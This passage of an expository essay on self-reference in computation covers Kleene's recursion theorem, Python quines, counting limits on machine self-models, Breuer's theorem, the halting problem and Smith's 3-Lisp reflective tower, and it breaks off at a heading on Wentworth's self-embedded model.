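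The eight-character program `print(8)` also prints its own length, but only because the programmer counted the characters beforehand. The longer program doesn't contain the number 49. It computes it from its own text, which it could also use in other ways. If we replace `len(t)` with `t[::-1]` in both places, Python prints the program backwards. Any other instruction would also work, though one with quotation marks or percent signs needs more care. An instruction of *U* characters gives a program of 23 + 2*U* characters, since the instruction has to appear twice, as in the quine. For `print(len(t))`, *U* is 13, which gives 49.

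Case uses the theorem to obtain a program that decides whether its input is its own text. Let *p* take a text and some data, and output 1 if they are identical and 0 if they aren't. The recursion theorem then supplies a program *e* that outputs 1 when its input is *e* and 0 for every other input. In Python this takes 57 characters:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(input()==t)';t=s%s;print(input()==t)
```

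The program prints True if we type in exactly this line, and False for anything else. If we add a space to the end of the program file, Python ignores it, so the program still compares its input with the original 57 characters and prints False when we type in the new 58-character text. The program reconstructs its text from the template without reading the file, so the text is correct only as long as the template matches the rest of the program.

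Programs can also use one another's texts. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) uses a later version of the theorem, due to Raymond Smullyan, that covers several programs at once. A computer can turn any finite number of program templates, each of which may refer to the finished text of any program in the group, into programs that fit these references. A simple case is two programs that each print the other's text. The paper compares the single-program construction to a translator that takes any program with an extra input for its own source code and returns one that no longer needs that input.

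### Rogers's version and what stays fixed

Many textbooks state the theorem in a form due to Hartley Rogers. Let *f* be a computable way of transforming programs, one that returns a program for every program we give it. It might rename variables, delete every third line or translate all numbers into Roman numerals. Then there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as its transformed version does:

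> run(*e*, *x*) = run(*f*(*e*), *x*) for every *x*.

To derive this from Kleene's version, let *p* be the program that takes a text *v* and data *x*, computes *f*(*v*), and runs the resulting program on *x*. Kleene's version supplies an *e* with run(*e*, *x*) = run(*p*, *e*, *x*), which equals run(*f*(*e*), *x*) by the definition of *p*. So *e* obtains its own text, applies *f* to it and runs the result. It follows that nobody can write a tool that changes the behaviour of every program.

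Kleene's version follows from Rogers's by an even shorter argument. Given *p*, let *f*(*v*) be *S*(*p*, *v*), the program *p* with *v* fixed as its first input. By Rogers's version, some program *e* behaves as *S*(*p*, *e*) does, so run(*e*, *x*) = run(*S*(*p*, *e*), *x*), which equals run(*p*, *e*, *x*) by the s-m-n theorem.

The program *e* is a fixed point of *f* only in its behaviour. The text of *f*(*e*) may differ from the text of *e*, and for some *f* it must. *Monoidal computer I* (2012) gives the example of adding 1 to a number. This changes every number, yet if we number all programs, some program behaves exactly like the next one on the list.

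The quine gives a more concrete example. Let *f* wrap any text in `print("` and `")`. This makes every text nine characters longer, so no text is a fixed point. But if we apply *f* to the 31-character quine `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`, the result is a 40-character program that prints those 31 characters, and so does the quine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives quines from the theorem in this way, and von Neumann's self-reproducing machine too, by letting *f* produce instructions for building the machine that a text describes. (The paper states Rogers's version but gives it Kleene's name, which is common.)

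Rogers's version of the theorem gives a fixed point even for a transformation that changes every output. Let *f*(*e*) be a program that runs *e* and adds 1 to its output. If *e* never halts on any input, neither does *f*(*e*), so the two behave alike. In Karper's FOR language, every program halts, so this *f* has no fixed point, because no output equals itself plus 1. Rogers's version therefore fails in FOR, although Kleene's holds. The derivation of Rogers's version fails where *p* has to run the program *f*(*v*), because no FOR program can run all the others.

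The terminology adds to the difficulty. Jones calls Rogers's *e* a "syntactic fixpoint", although the equation he gives is about what the programs compute. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) correctly says that every computable transformation of program texts has a *semantic* fixed point, meaning a program that behaves the same after the transformation. It also reports that Samuel Moelius compared many formulations of the theorem in detail and judged Kleene's the most natural and general. Kleene's version is certainly the more useful one for self-models, because it states explicitly that *e* can use its own text. In some unusual programming systems that can compute everything computable, Rogers's version holds but no program prints its own text.

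### The same trick in logic and in general

Kurt Gödel had used a similar construction for sentences in 1931, and logicians now call the general result the diagonal lemma. In a theory with enough arithmetic, we can number the sentences and formulas so that the theory can make statements about them through their numbers. The lemma says that for any property the theory can express, there is a sentence *G* such that the theory proves that *G* holds exactly when *G*'s number has the property. To construct *G*, we take the formula "filling in formula number *v* with its own number gives a sentence that has the property", and fill in *v* with that formula's own number. If the property is "not provable", *G* in effect states its own unprovability, and Gödel concluded that if the theory is consistent, it leaves some truths unproved. Alfred Tarski showed that a theory of this kind can't express truth,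 because it could then also express "not true", and *G* would be the liar paradox. Case distinguishes such sentences from the machines in Kleene's theorem by saying that self-referential sentences assert something about themselves, while self-referential machines compute something about themselves.

In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere described the pattern that such proofs have in common. Imagine an infinite table whose rows and columns have the same labels, and some operation *t* on the entries. Go down the diagonal, apply *t* to each entry, and write the results in a list. If this list is itself one of the rows, say row *c*, then the entry where row *c* meets column *c* has to equal *t* of itself, so it is a fixed point of *t*. If *t* has no fixed point, the list can't be in the table. Georg Cantor's proof that no table contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s takes the second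 option, with *t* swapping 0 and 1. Kleene's proof takes the first. Put the program *S*(*v*, *w*) in row *v* and column *w*. The diagonal then consists of the programs *S*(*v*, *v*), the row of *q* applies *p* to each of them, and *e* is the entry where this row meets the diagonal. (Entries count as equal here if they behave alike.)

### What self-description costs

The theorem would be of little practical interest if *e* were extremely long or slow. Case reports two relevant results from a 1994 book he wrote with James Royer. In any natural programming system with an efficient way of coding programs, a computer can produce *e* from *p* in time proportional to the length of *p*, and the running time of *e* is at most a constant multiple of the length of *p* plus the running time of *p*. So a program that uses its own description spends setup time proportional to its length on each run, and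 otherwise takes about as long as a program given the description from outside.

The constant multiple can be large, though. Jones built the constructions on a computer and found the resulting programs "large and slow". In experiments with Moss's language, even a small *p* led to a program that spent between 20,000 and 40,000 steps reconstructing its own text before reading its input. Kleene's construction took about twice as long in the same language. This work is wasted when *p* ignores the text and simply returns its data, because *e* still writes out its whole text and then discards it. Jones reports that Guillaume Bonfante solved this problem by adding a step to *S* that removes instructions whose results the program never uses.

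The time needed to build *e* depends heavily on how programs are represented. Kleene's original proof codes them as products of prime powers, which are impractical to compute with. In TINY, programs are trees, and the computer can store their repeated parts once. Building *e* takes the same time whatever the length of *p*, because *S* only rearranges pointers to existing pieces. The printed text of *e* may be considerably longer than the structure in memory, since it repeats the shared parts.

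The worst result concerned recursion, the technique of defining a function in terms of itself. The factorial of 5, for example, is 5 times the factorial of 4. Kleene's theorem lets a language without recursion imitate it. A factorial program outputs 1 if its input is 0. Otherwise it obtains its own text, uses an interpreter to run that text on the next smaller number, and multiplies the result by its input. This method shows that even Turing machines, whose design includes no recursion, can compute recursively defined functions. But each copy of the program runs the next copy through another interpreter, down to input 0. If each layer slowed the computation tenfold, the factorial of 5 would take 100,000 times as long as it should. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues found that the time grew exponentially with the input.

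That doesn't contradict Royer and Case, whose bound includes the running time of *p*. In this example, *p*'s interpreting takes nearly all of the time. Running the text becomes slow, even though obtaining it still takes little time.

Jones and colleagues got around the problem by changing the language. They added a symbol whose value is always the text of the running program, which the interpreter already has, and a command for running a text without a further layer of interpretation. The factorial program then took time proportional to its input, although every program in the language now had to run through an interpreter. Jones calls the solution "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)". Quine-writers regard this method as cheating, but the recursion theorem shows that it adds no computational power, because whatever a program computes using the symbol, another program can compute without it.

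### What self-description buys

Case claims that self-reference has two benefits, short proofs and programs, and winning strategies in certain games, though he says it isn't needed to compute everything computable. His main example of the first benefit is a small program that decides a huge finite set, meaning that it answers yes for each member and no for everything else. The obvious way to do this is to store a list of the members, which takes more room as the set grows.

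For any computable function *H*, however fast it grows, Case proves that some program *e* decides a finite set with more than *H*(*n*) members, where *n* is the size of *e* in bits. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, measures its size *n*, computes *H*(*n*), and answers yes to the *H*(*n*) + 1 whole numbers from 0 to *H*(*n*) and no to all others.

For a concrete case, measure size in characters and let *H*(*n*) be 2 to the power *n*:

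```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(int(input())<=2**len(t))';t=s%s;print(int(input())<=2**len(t))
```

This program has 83 characters. The only non-negative integers it accepts are those up to 2^83, which is about 10^25 numbers, too many for the program to contain a list of them.

But a program without self-reference works just as well. `print(int(input())<=2**99)` has 26 characters and accepts far more than 2^26 numbers. The programmer only has to include a number larger than the program's length, which is easy because a number grows much faster than the space needed to write it down. The same idea works for a more complicated *H* with a little care. Self-reference saves the programmer from having to find a suitable number, because the program computes its own length. So the example supports Case's claim about short proofs better than any claim that a program needs its own description to be small.

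Case also proves a stronger version, in which *H* may grow faster than every computable function. *H* only needs to be limiting-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the correct value of *H*(*n*), even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The self-referential program goes through the whole numbers in order. It accepts a number *x* if the count of smaller numbers it accepts is no greater than the current guess. Once the guesses have settled on *H*(*n*), it keeps accepting numbers until it has more than *H*(*n*), then rejects the rest. To decide whether to accept *x*, it needs its own answers only for smaller numbers, so it always finishes.

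The games have two moves. Player 1 chooses *H*, and player 2 replies with a program, trying to make the theorem hold for that *H*. Player 2 wins by choosing a program that applies *H* to its own size and accepts one more number than the result. Case treats the proof that no program can solve the halting problem as a game of the same kind. He suggests that human self-reflection "quite possibly" evolved for similar reasons, because compact brains and winning strategies helped our ancestors survive. This suggestion is speculative, and the theorem concerns complete descriptions of programs, whereas Case himself says that people can't observe their own neural wiring.

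### Programming systems without the theorem

The proof assumes that the programming system has an editing program *S*. Every system that logicians call acceptable has one. A system is acceptable if a program can translate any other language into it, and *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation* notes that any reasonable general-purpose language meets this standard condition. Case mentions "not-so-natural" systems that can compute everything computable but in which Kleene's theorem fails.

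Both versions of the theorem fail in a system that Richard Friedberg constructed in 1958, a numbered list of programs in which every computable partial function appears exactly once. Python has infinitely many programs that double a number, but Friedberg's system has only one. Since no two of its programs behave alike, a program whose behaviour is unchanged by a transformation must itself be unchanged. Adding 1 to a program's number always gives a different program, so Rogers's version fails. Kleene's version must fail too, because Rogers's version can be derived from it using only what Friedberg's system has. The system lacks *S*. It includes a program for multiplying by 7, but no program can reliably find it from the program for multiplying two numbers.

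Such systems are useful for finding out what self-reference depends on. James Royer's book *A Connotational Theory of Program Structure* compares programming systems by their control structures, which are ways of building programs out of other programs. If-then-else, for example, combines three programs into a new one that uses the answer of the first to decide which of the other two to run. Self-reference, the ability to turn any *p* into the matching *e*, counts as a control structure too. *Machine Self-Reference* gives Royer's result that neither of these can be built from the other alone, but a system that has both can build every control structure.

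The result depends on being able to *find* *e*. In some unusual systems a suitable *e* exists for every *p*, but no program can produce it from *p*. Case and Moelius (2011) looked for a control structure that complements this weaker kind of self-reference as if-then-else complements the stronger kind. They proved that no control structure can do this if, as with if-then-else, the behaviour of the new program depends only on the behaviour of its parts. The control structures that do work must also depend on something else about the parts, though some of Case and Moelius's examples differ only very slightly from the ordinary kind.

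## Can a machine describe its whole present state as well as its program?

Kleene's theorem lets a program use its own description, but not its own state, such as the current count in the museum's program. This difference explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* reports that the self-description of any system is always incomplete, and credits a 1993 book by the physicist Karl Svozil for a comparison with Gödel's theorem. Yet Svozil (2016) proves in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. The proof uses Kleene's theorem to obtain a quine, a program that outputs its own number whatever its input. Svozil's result is therefore about a system's description, while the incompleteness results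 are about its states.

The size objection, that a part of a machine has too few possible states to represent the whole, is also about states. We can see how much this objection rules out by considering a very small memory.

### Counting the states of an eight-bit memory

Suppose a machine's memory has eight bits, and the first four are a field reserved for the self-model. The memory has 2^8 = 256 possible states, and the field has 2^4 = 16 possible contents. For the field to describe anything, we need a *decoding*, a fixed rule that assigns one state of the whole memory to each possible content of the field. A state is self-describing if decoding its field gives all eight bits of that state.

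Under any decoding, at most 16 of the 256 states are self-describing. The four-bit field has 16 possible contents, and the decoding assigns only one state to each. A self-describing state must be the one assigned to its own field's contents, so no two self-describing states can have the same four bits there. In at least 240 states, therefore, the self-model is wrong about something.

One decoding that reaches 16 is "the field, followed by four zeros", which turns 1011 into 10110000. When the memory is in the state 10110000, the description is correct in every bit, including the four that make up the description itself. The same is true for the other 15 possible contents of the field.

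Other decodings do worse. If we flip every bit of the field before adding the zeros, 1011 becomes 01000000, whose field is 0100. Flipping always changes the field, so no state describes itself. A random decoding has one self-describing state on average, because each of the 16 contents has a 1 in 16 chance of decoding to a state whose field has the same contents.

By the same argument, if a memory has *n* bits and contains a field of *k* bits, at most 2^*k* of its 2^*n* states can be self-describing, or one in 2^(*n*−*k*).

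| Bits in memory | Bits in the field | Bits outside it | Largest possible share of self-describing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | about 1 in 3 × 10^150 |

The share of states that can describe themselves depends only on the number of bits outside the field. Adding four bits to the eight-bit memory and giving them all to the self-model still leaves four bits outside, so the share stays at 1 in 16. Every state can describe itself only if the field takes up the whole memory. The "model" is then just the memory, with nothing left over to use it.

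The decoding has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise we could make any single state, such as 10110110, describe itself by stipulating that 1011 means 10110110. The decoding would then supply the four bits that the field lacks, much as the interpreter supplied the output of the one-letter quine `q`.

So no scheme lets every state describe itself, as the size objection holds, but some states still can. The state 10110000 contains an exact description of itself, with no smaller description inside that one. Case's robot seemed to face a regress if the writing on its board had to describe the writing too. The eight-bit machine's field must also describe itself, but this only requires solving an equation. The solution is four bits that decode to a state with those same four bits in its field. Royce's limiting point solved an equation of this kind, *x* = 4 + *x*/10. Whether the machine's equation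 has a solution depends on the decoding.

### Leaving a hole for the model

A machine could build a self-model by inspecting its memory and writing down what it finds. Writing changes the memory, however, which can make even a modest self-model inaccurate. Suppose the eight-bit machine uses its field only to record, in binary, how many 1s the whole memory contains.

| 1s outside the field | Field contents that give the correct total |
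|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 (zero) or 0001 (one) |
| 1 | 0010 (two) or 0011 (three) |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 0100 (four) or 0101 (five) |
| 4 | 0110 (six) or 0111 (seven) |

With two 1s outside the field, the machine can't record the correct total, even though the field is large enough to hold the number. If it writes three, as 0011, it adds two more 1s and the total is four. If it writes four, as 0100, it adds only one and the total is three.

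The solution is to record only the number of 1s *outside* the field and let the decoding add those inside it. The machine then writes 0010 for the two outside, and the decoding adds the single 1 in 0010 to get three. This always works because filling in the field doesn't change the number it has to record.

In an online discussion of MIRI's line about the agent's head, one commenter described the general method using "files with holes". We treat the place reserved for the model as a hole, compress everything around it, and put the compressed data into the hole. Compressing a file means rewriting it in a shorter form from which a computer can recover the original exactly. To decode the result, we expand the compressed data and then copy the unexpanded data into the hole, which serves the same purpose as the `%r` in the quine.

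In a 1,000-bit memory, an 80-bit hole has room for ten eight-bit characters. If the other 920 bits alternate between 0 and 1, the six characters `01*460` describe them completely, and four blanks fill the rest of the hole. The memory then contains an exact description of all 1,000 bits. But if the other 920 bits follow no pattern, a description of them probably won't fit, because there are 2^920 ways to fill those bits and only 2^80 ways to fill the hole.

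If the field is as large as the rest of the machine, it can describe the rest without compression. In the eight-bit machine, we can use the decoding "the field, written twice", which turns 0110 into 01100110. Like the decoding with zeros, it has 16 self-describing states, but it is far more useful because the machine can make its self-model accurate whatever the four outer bits are, by copying them into the field. The decoding with zeros allows an accurate self-model only when those bits are 0000.

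This weakens the size objection considerably. The field can't have a different content for each state of the whole machine, but a machine that can set its own field only needs a suitable content for each state of *the rest* of the machine. Half of the memory is enough for that. But the rest includes whatever the machine uses to do the copying, such as temporary results and a record of which instruction comes next, and these change as it copies. The machine has to describe the values they will have when it finishes, so it can record them as zero and reset them to zero at the end.

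### An agent in a larger world

The same reasoning applies to an agent describing its surroundings as well as itself. If a 100-bit agent is part of a 1,000-bit world, the other 900 bits have 2^900 possible arrangements, but the agent has only 2^100 states. The commenter who proposed files with holes accepted that an agent smaller than half of its environment can't encode every possible arrangement of the bits outside it, even if it can set its own state freely.

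But an agent only needs to be able to describe the world it lives in and perhaps some likely alternatives, not every possible world. A large world that follows simple laws from a simple beginning has a short description. The agent would also need to know where it is in that world, but this needn't take much room, since 20 bits are enough to pick out one cell among a million. The commenter allowed that even our own universe might fit inside some agent's head, if the universe turned out to be a simulation with a finite definition and the agent were large enough.

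Demski and Garrabrant similarly concede that a small agent might know the true laws and starting conditions. MIRI's claim that a fully detailed self-model must be as big as the agent is therefore false in general, though it is true of details that no shorter description captures. If chance events affect the world, each outcome adds information, and the laws and starting conditions no longer determine the present state. An agent that has only the laws and starting conditions must also calculate the present state, which may take far more time than it has.

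### Snapshots and looking things up

Some readers who argued about Bensinger's footnote in 2013 were less interested in exact descriptions than in what a program can find out about its state. After one pointed out that a quine omits the registers and main memory, another replied that this would count against *any* self-representation, because one always has to stop at some level, and even a full list of memory contents leaves out the quarks and leptons.

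That is a fair point, but the levels aren't equally important. Engineers design digital computers so that, barring faults, the bits determine what the computer does next, whatever the individual atoms are doing. A record of every bit therefore includes everything the computation depends on, while a record of the source code alone may omit much of it. The reader who raised the point about memory compared relying on source code alone to trying to explain a bad mood by examining one's genome, but conceded that a genome isn't much like source code.

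The same reader acknowledged that a program could take a snapshot of its state and examine that, but it would then be seeing a past version of itself. How much this matters depends on how fast the state changes. A snapshot of the museum's count is out of date as soon as the next visitor arrives, while one of a trained neural network's weights stays accurate until someone trains the network further.

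A full snapshot also needs enough storage. A four-bit field has only 16 possible values, so it can't record which of 256 states the machine was in a moment ago. Ordinary computers avoid this problem by excluding the storage from the snapshot. When a laptop hibernates, it copies its main memory to a disk, and the copy doesn't have to describe the disk. An AI could likewise build an exact replica of itself outside itself, though one commenter thought such a replica would be more like a cheat sheet than a belief.

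Another commenter proposed doing without snapshots. A program that runs on dedicated hardware and receives no input could use its own description to recalculate any earlier state, given enough room for the calculation. If it did receive input, it would also need a full record of that input. The program could also describe one of its future states in full. It would note the size of its memory, treat that number as shorthand for the same number of zeros, and then set all its memory to zero. The description is complete and accurate, but it is erased by the time the program reaches the state it describes.

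Programs can also read their own data. Another reader pointed out that a method in a Python object, which bundles data with the functions that work on it, can read everything in that object. The reply was that Bensinger's footnote describes a limit on what an agent can represent at one time, not on what it can find out over time. An agent might be able to quickly look up any small part of itself without ever representing all the parts together.

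Suppose the eight-bit machine uses seven bits for data and the eighth for answers. It can look up any of the seven, but each answer overwrites the last, so it never has a second copy of all seven. It can still answer some questions about all of them together. To find out whether the number of 1s is odd, it sets the answer bit to 0, then reads the seven bits in turn and flips the answer bit for each 1. This works as long as the data don't change during the reading. For many purposes, looking up a component takes less work than keeping a copy of it up to date, so a machine may have little use for a complete model of its state.

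### Breuer's theorem

Physicists have studied a similar problem, "measurement from inside", in which the observer is part of the observed system. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or by chance. As a corollary, observers cannot measure the quantum correlations (EPR correlations) between themselves and an outside system.

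*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) restates the theorem using two maps. A *restriction* takes a state of the whole system and keeps only the observer's part. If the field is the observer in our eight-bit machine, the restriction of 10110110 is 1011. When two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer can't tell them apart. An *inference map* goes from the observer's state back to a state of the whole. It can be ambiguous, since a field of 1011, for example, is compatible with 16 states of the memory.

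In this form, the argument assumes that whatever the observer knows at a given moment makes a difference to the observer's own state at that moment, and that the whole system has at least two possible states in which the observer's state is the same. The second assumption fails if the laws governing the eight-bit machine keep the outer bits at 0000 forever, because only 16 states are then possible and the field is different in each. But the outer bits then carry no information of their own, so the observer has nothing to find out about them.

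For a finite machine, Breuer's conclusion follows from counting, because 256 states can't all have different restrictions when only 16 restrictions exist. Counting gives more detail than Breuer's theorem, since it also limits how many states can describe themselves, but the theorem is more general because it also covers machines with infinitely many states. For example, Royce's infinitely detailed map has as many points as England and can show every point of the country. But if a tree falls somewhere off the map, England changes and the map stays the same until someone redraws it, so the map can't distinguish England before the fall from England after it.

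Breuer's theorem also differs from the counting limit in that it concerns whether the observer can tell one state from another, rather than whether a self-model is correct. Under the decoding that adds four zeros, the field in 10110000 describes the whole memory correctly. If the last bit changes to 1, the field stays the same but the description becomes wrong. A machine can thus have a perfect model of its present state without being able to tell from the model alone that it is perfect.

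In quantum mechanics, the result also depends on how one calculates the restriction. Breuer used the partial trace, a standard way to describe one part of a quantum system on its own. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) uses a different method and reaches a different conclusion from Breuer's about whether an observer inside a system could notice the collapse of its quantum state. The dispute doesn't affect ordinary computer memory, where the restriction is the contents of the field.

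### Can a machine check its model of itself?

If the machine can't confirm the model's accuracy from the model alone, it has to check the model against the rest of itself. Svozil argues that self-inspection has limits because measuring a thing disturbs it. He represents this disturbance as a function that changes every possible outcome, and so has no fixed point. A diagonal argument of the kind Lawvere described then shows that there is a self-measurement that no available procedure can carry out.

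This argument depends mostly on how much measuring a system disturbs it. Svozil accepts that in classical physics we could make the disturbance as small as we like, for instance by using a very light pendulum to measure a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because the measuring device and the object must exchange at least one quantum. But computer memory has a wide margin for error. Reading a stored bit may disturb some electrons without turning a 0 into a 1, so Svozil's limit applies to the exact physical state of the chip and not to the data on it.

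*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) gives an argument that relies on neither disturbance nor size. Aerts calls an observer perfect for some yes-or-no property if it answers correctly whatever state the observed system is in. The observer must also be able to run the test with yes and no swapped, because an answer is worthless if it would have been the same either way. When an observer examines itself, the swapped setting is one of its own states. Suppose in this state it considers whether it is a perfect observer, and the answer comes out as no. Then it has observed itself correctly, so the answer should have been yes.

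Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. An observer could still be right about most things with high probability, but it couldn't confirm by its own observation that it is perfect. Another observer could confirm this for it, but would have the same problem. Perfect observation is a very demanding standard because the observer has to be right in every state it could be in. A computer with one reliable checking routine can do useful self-inspection without meeting that standard.

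Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make a more recent argument about size in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. Every measurement needs a standard of comparison, such as a metre stick, and a system has to build its standards out of its own parts. They argue that, in any case of interest, building a standard that reads a given number of bits takes more than that number of two-state parts. The standard therefore can't read enough bits to count its own parts, so a system can't determine by observation what it is able to observe. Adding a component to supervise the others doesn't help. They conclude that self-representation "can at best be heuristic".

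That is too strong as a claim about descriptions. A number is much shorter than the collection it counts, and 20 bits are enough to record that a machine has a million parts. The machine may be unable to *measure* each part, but it can have correct information about itself from another source. The 49-character Python program reports its own length correctly without measuring anything, because its template supplies the text. Fields and colleagues add, citing Rice's theorem, that even a system with the text of its program can't in general determine what the program does. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but we can still understand particular ones. Anyone who reads the four lines of the museum's program can see that it counts visitors.

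## What happens when a program runs or predicts itself?

Kleene's theorem lets a program do anything we like with its own text, and one of the things it can do is run it. In Python, the command `exec` runs a text as a program. If we put it in place of `print` in the 31-character quine, we get a program of 29 characters:

```
s='s=%r;exec(s%%s)';exec(s%s)
```

The program reconstructs its own text and runs it, and each copy does the same. In practice, Python stops with an error when the nesting gets too deep, but with unlimited memory the program would never finish. The program has a complete description of itself, so the containment objection is no obstacle, but the objection that a machine predicting itself must simulate itself simulating itself still applies.

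### The running time of a self-simulation

Suppose a program obtains its own text in *a* steps and then uses an interpreter to run that text, to the end, on the same input. The interpreter spends *c* steps on each step of the copy. If the whole program takes *T* steps, the copy must also take *T* steps, because it is the same program with the same input. So

> *T* = *a* + *cT*.

Obtaining the text takes time, so *a* is greater than 0. The interpreter needs at least one step for each step it imitates, so *c* is at least 1. The right-hand side is therefore larger than *T* by at least *a*. No finite *T* satisfies the equation, so the program never halts.

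A faster computer doesn't help, because it shortens each step without reducing the number of steps. If *a* is 100 and *c* is 10, the first copy needs 1,000 real steps to obtain its text, and each later copy needs ten times as many as the one before. At a billion steps a second, the seventh copy needs one second to obtain its text, the tenth needs 17 minutes, and the fifteenth needs about three years.

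The equation would have a solution if *c* could be less than 1. With *c* = 1/2, for example, *T* = 2*a*. But each copy would then have to run twice as fast as the one containing it, and infinitely many copies would have to finish, in times of *a*, *a*/2, *a*/4 and so on. No computer can do this, because every computer has a shortest possible step, just as a printed map has a smallest dot.

A program can run its own text and still halt. The factorial program built with Kleene's theorem does, because each copy gets a smaller input. The regress arises only when a program runs its own text on the same input without stopping early.

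The equation rules out only one method of prediction, and a program can still predict what it will do in other ways. For example, `print('This program prints one line')` correctly predicts its own output without simulating anything.

### The halting problem

Other methods have limits too. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Case gives a proof that uses self-reference directly.

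Suppose we had a halting-tester, a program that takes the text of any program and an input for it, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". It may work by simulation, by mathematical proof or in some way nobody has thought of. We can use it to write the following program *p*:

```
read v, x
give v and x to the tester
if the tester outputs "halts", loop forever
if the tester outputs "runs forever", stop
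```

By the recursion theorem, some program *e* runs the tester on its own text, then loops forever if the tester outputs "halts" and stops if it outputs "runs forever". The tester is wrong about *e* either way, so no tester is always right.

In Case's drawings, the tester is a machine with a screen that shows YES or NO. Case builds a larger machine around it, with a part that does the opposite of whatever the screen shows. A mirror lets the larger machine show its own mechanism to the tester inside it.

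Suppose a tester runs any program for a million steps and outputs "runs forever" if the program hasn't halted by then. The program *e* runs this tester on *e*'s own text, which takes more than a million steps. The tester outputs "runs forever", and *e* then halts, so the tester is wrong. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the *e* built from the new tester still has to run that tester as part of its own computation, and so takes longer than the tester does.

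We could instead allow a tester to give no answer, as long as it never gives a wrong one. Such a tester can't answer for its matching *e*, so *e* waits forever. Anyone who trusts the tester can then work out that *e* runs forever, but the tester can't report this. We could add this answer to the tester as a special case, but the improved tester would have its own matching *e*.

The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A machine with eight bits of memory and no input has only 256 states. If it hasn't halted after 256 steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat forever. A tester can therefore determine whether an eight-bit machine halts by simulating it for 256 steps, but this tester needs more memory than the machine has, because it must store the machine's eight bits and also count the steps.

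### Reading the text instead of running it

The halting theorem rules out a tester that is right about every program, but for any given program and input, some tester is right. Either the tester that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "runs forever" is correct. Every tester fails on some program constructed to defeat it, though most programs aren't constructed that way.

A program can therefore often predict its own behaviour by examining its text. Suppose we use only a small part of Python, in which a `while` instruction is the only way to repeat anything. A program without one must halt, because it carries out each instruction once and then reaches the end. The following program checks whether its own text contains the word:

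```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print("while" in t)';t=s%s;print("while" in t)
```

The program prints True, although it has no `while` instruction, because the search instruction has to contain that word. If we write `"whi"+"le"` in both places, Python joins the two halves only when it runs the program, so the search returns False. The program has then correctly established that it will halt. The check reads the text once and doesn't run any of it.

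As the first version shows, a simple test of the text may raise a false alarm. A cautious checker would report only "no `while`, so it halts" or "don't know", and would never be wrong. More thorough checkers can handle many programs with loops, but by the halting theorem, no checker can handle them all.

Examining a program's text can also establish what it does on infinitely many inputs, which test runs can't cover. For example, if a program's one instruction is to read a whole number and print its double, we can see that it always prints an even number. Case's machine can likewise determine from its own text that it computes a strictly increasing function.

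### Simulating a limited number of steps

A program that does run itself can avoid the regress by setting a limit in advance. Suppose it obtains its own text, simulates the first million steps of its run, prints the simulated state and stops. With *a* = 100 and *c* = 10 as before, this takes 100 + 10 × 1,000,000 steps, or just over ten million.

The simulated program also starts to simulate itself, because it follows the same text. But it has only a million steps, and it uses 100 of them to obtain its text. The remaining 999,900 are enough for 99,990 steps of the next copy.

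| Copy | Steps it completes | What it is doing when the simulation stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | Simulating the second copy |
| Second | 99,990 | Simulating the third |
| Third | 9,989 | Simulating the fourth |
| Fourth | 988 | Simulating the fifth |
| Fifth | 88 | Still obtaining its text |

The nesting ends with the fifth copy, much as the maps on the 10-metre plot end with a single dot. The table accurately records the program's own state after a million steps, including the four unfinished simulations within it. Unlike the printed map, it leaves out no detail, because each copy covers an earlier and shorter part of the run rather than the whole run at a smaller scale.

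The drawback is that the simulation lags behind the program, reaching step 1,000,000 when the program is already past step 10,000,000. A higher limit makes the delay longer, and the simulation can't reach the program's own last step, whatever the limit. The program can still use the simulation to check how it reached its present state, but not to predict what it will do next.

### 3-Lisp and its infinite tower

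In his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described a way to work with an infinite series of interpreters without running them all. He used 3-Lisp, his version of the programming language Lisp. Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data, so it is fairly easy to write a Lisp interpreter in Lisp. Smith imagined that every 3-Lisp program is run by an interpreter written in 3-Lisp, which is run by another such interpreter, and so on without end.

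This tower lets a program examine and change how it is running. A program may contain *reflective procedures*, which run one level up, as if they were part of the interpreter. Such a procedure receives the expression the interpreter was working on, the current values of all the names in the program, and a record of the remaining work. If a program is about to divide by zero, for example, a reflective procedure could look up where the zero came from, replace it with another number and let the program continue.

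If an actual interpreter had to run at every level, the program at the bottom would never take its first step, because each interpreter would first need the one above it to run. But almost all of the levels predictably run the standard interpreter on the level below, so the computer can leave them out and run the bottom program directly. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the computer works out what state the interpreter one level up would have been in at that moment, creates that state and continues from there. If a reflective procedure calls another one, the computer creates one more level.

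A program can call only finitely many reflective procedures in a finite time, so the computer never has to create infinitely many levels. The programmer can still treat the tower as infinite because another level is always available, just as we can treat the whole numbers as infinite without writing them all down. A program that kept going up levels forever would never finish, but nothing in the language forces a program to do this.

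3-Lisp also deals with part of the problem of outdated snapshots. The lower level stops while the reflective procedure examines it, so the information about it is current. This information doesn't cover the reflective procedure itself, whose state is available only from the level above. So at any moment the program has complete access to the levels below the one that is running, but not to that level itself.

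### Wentworth's self-embedded model

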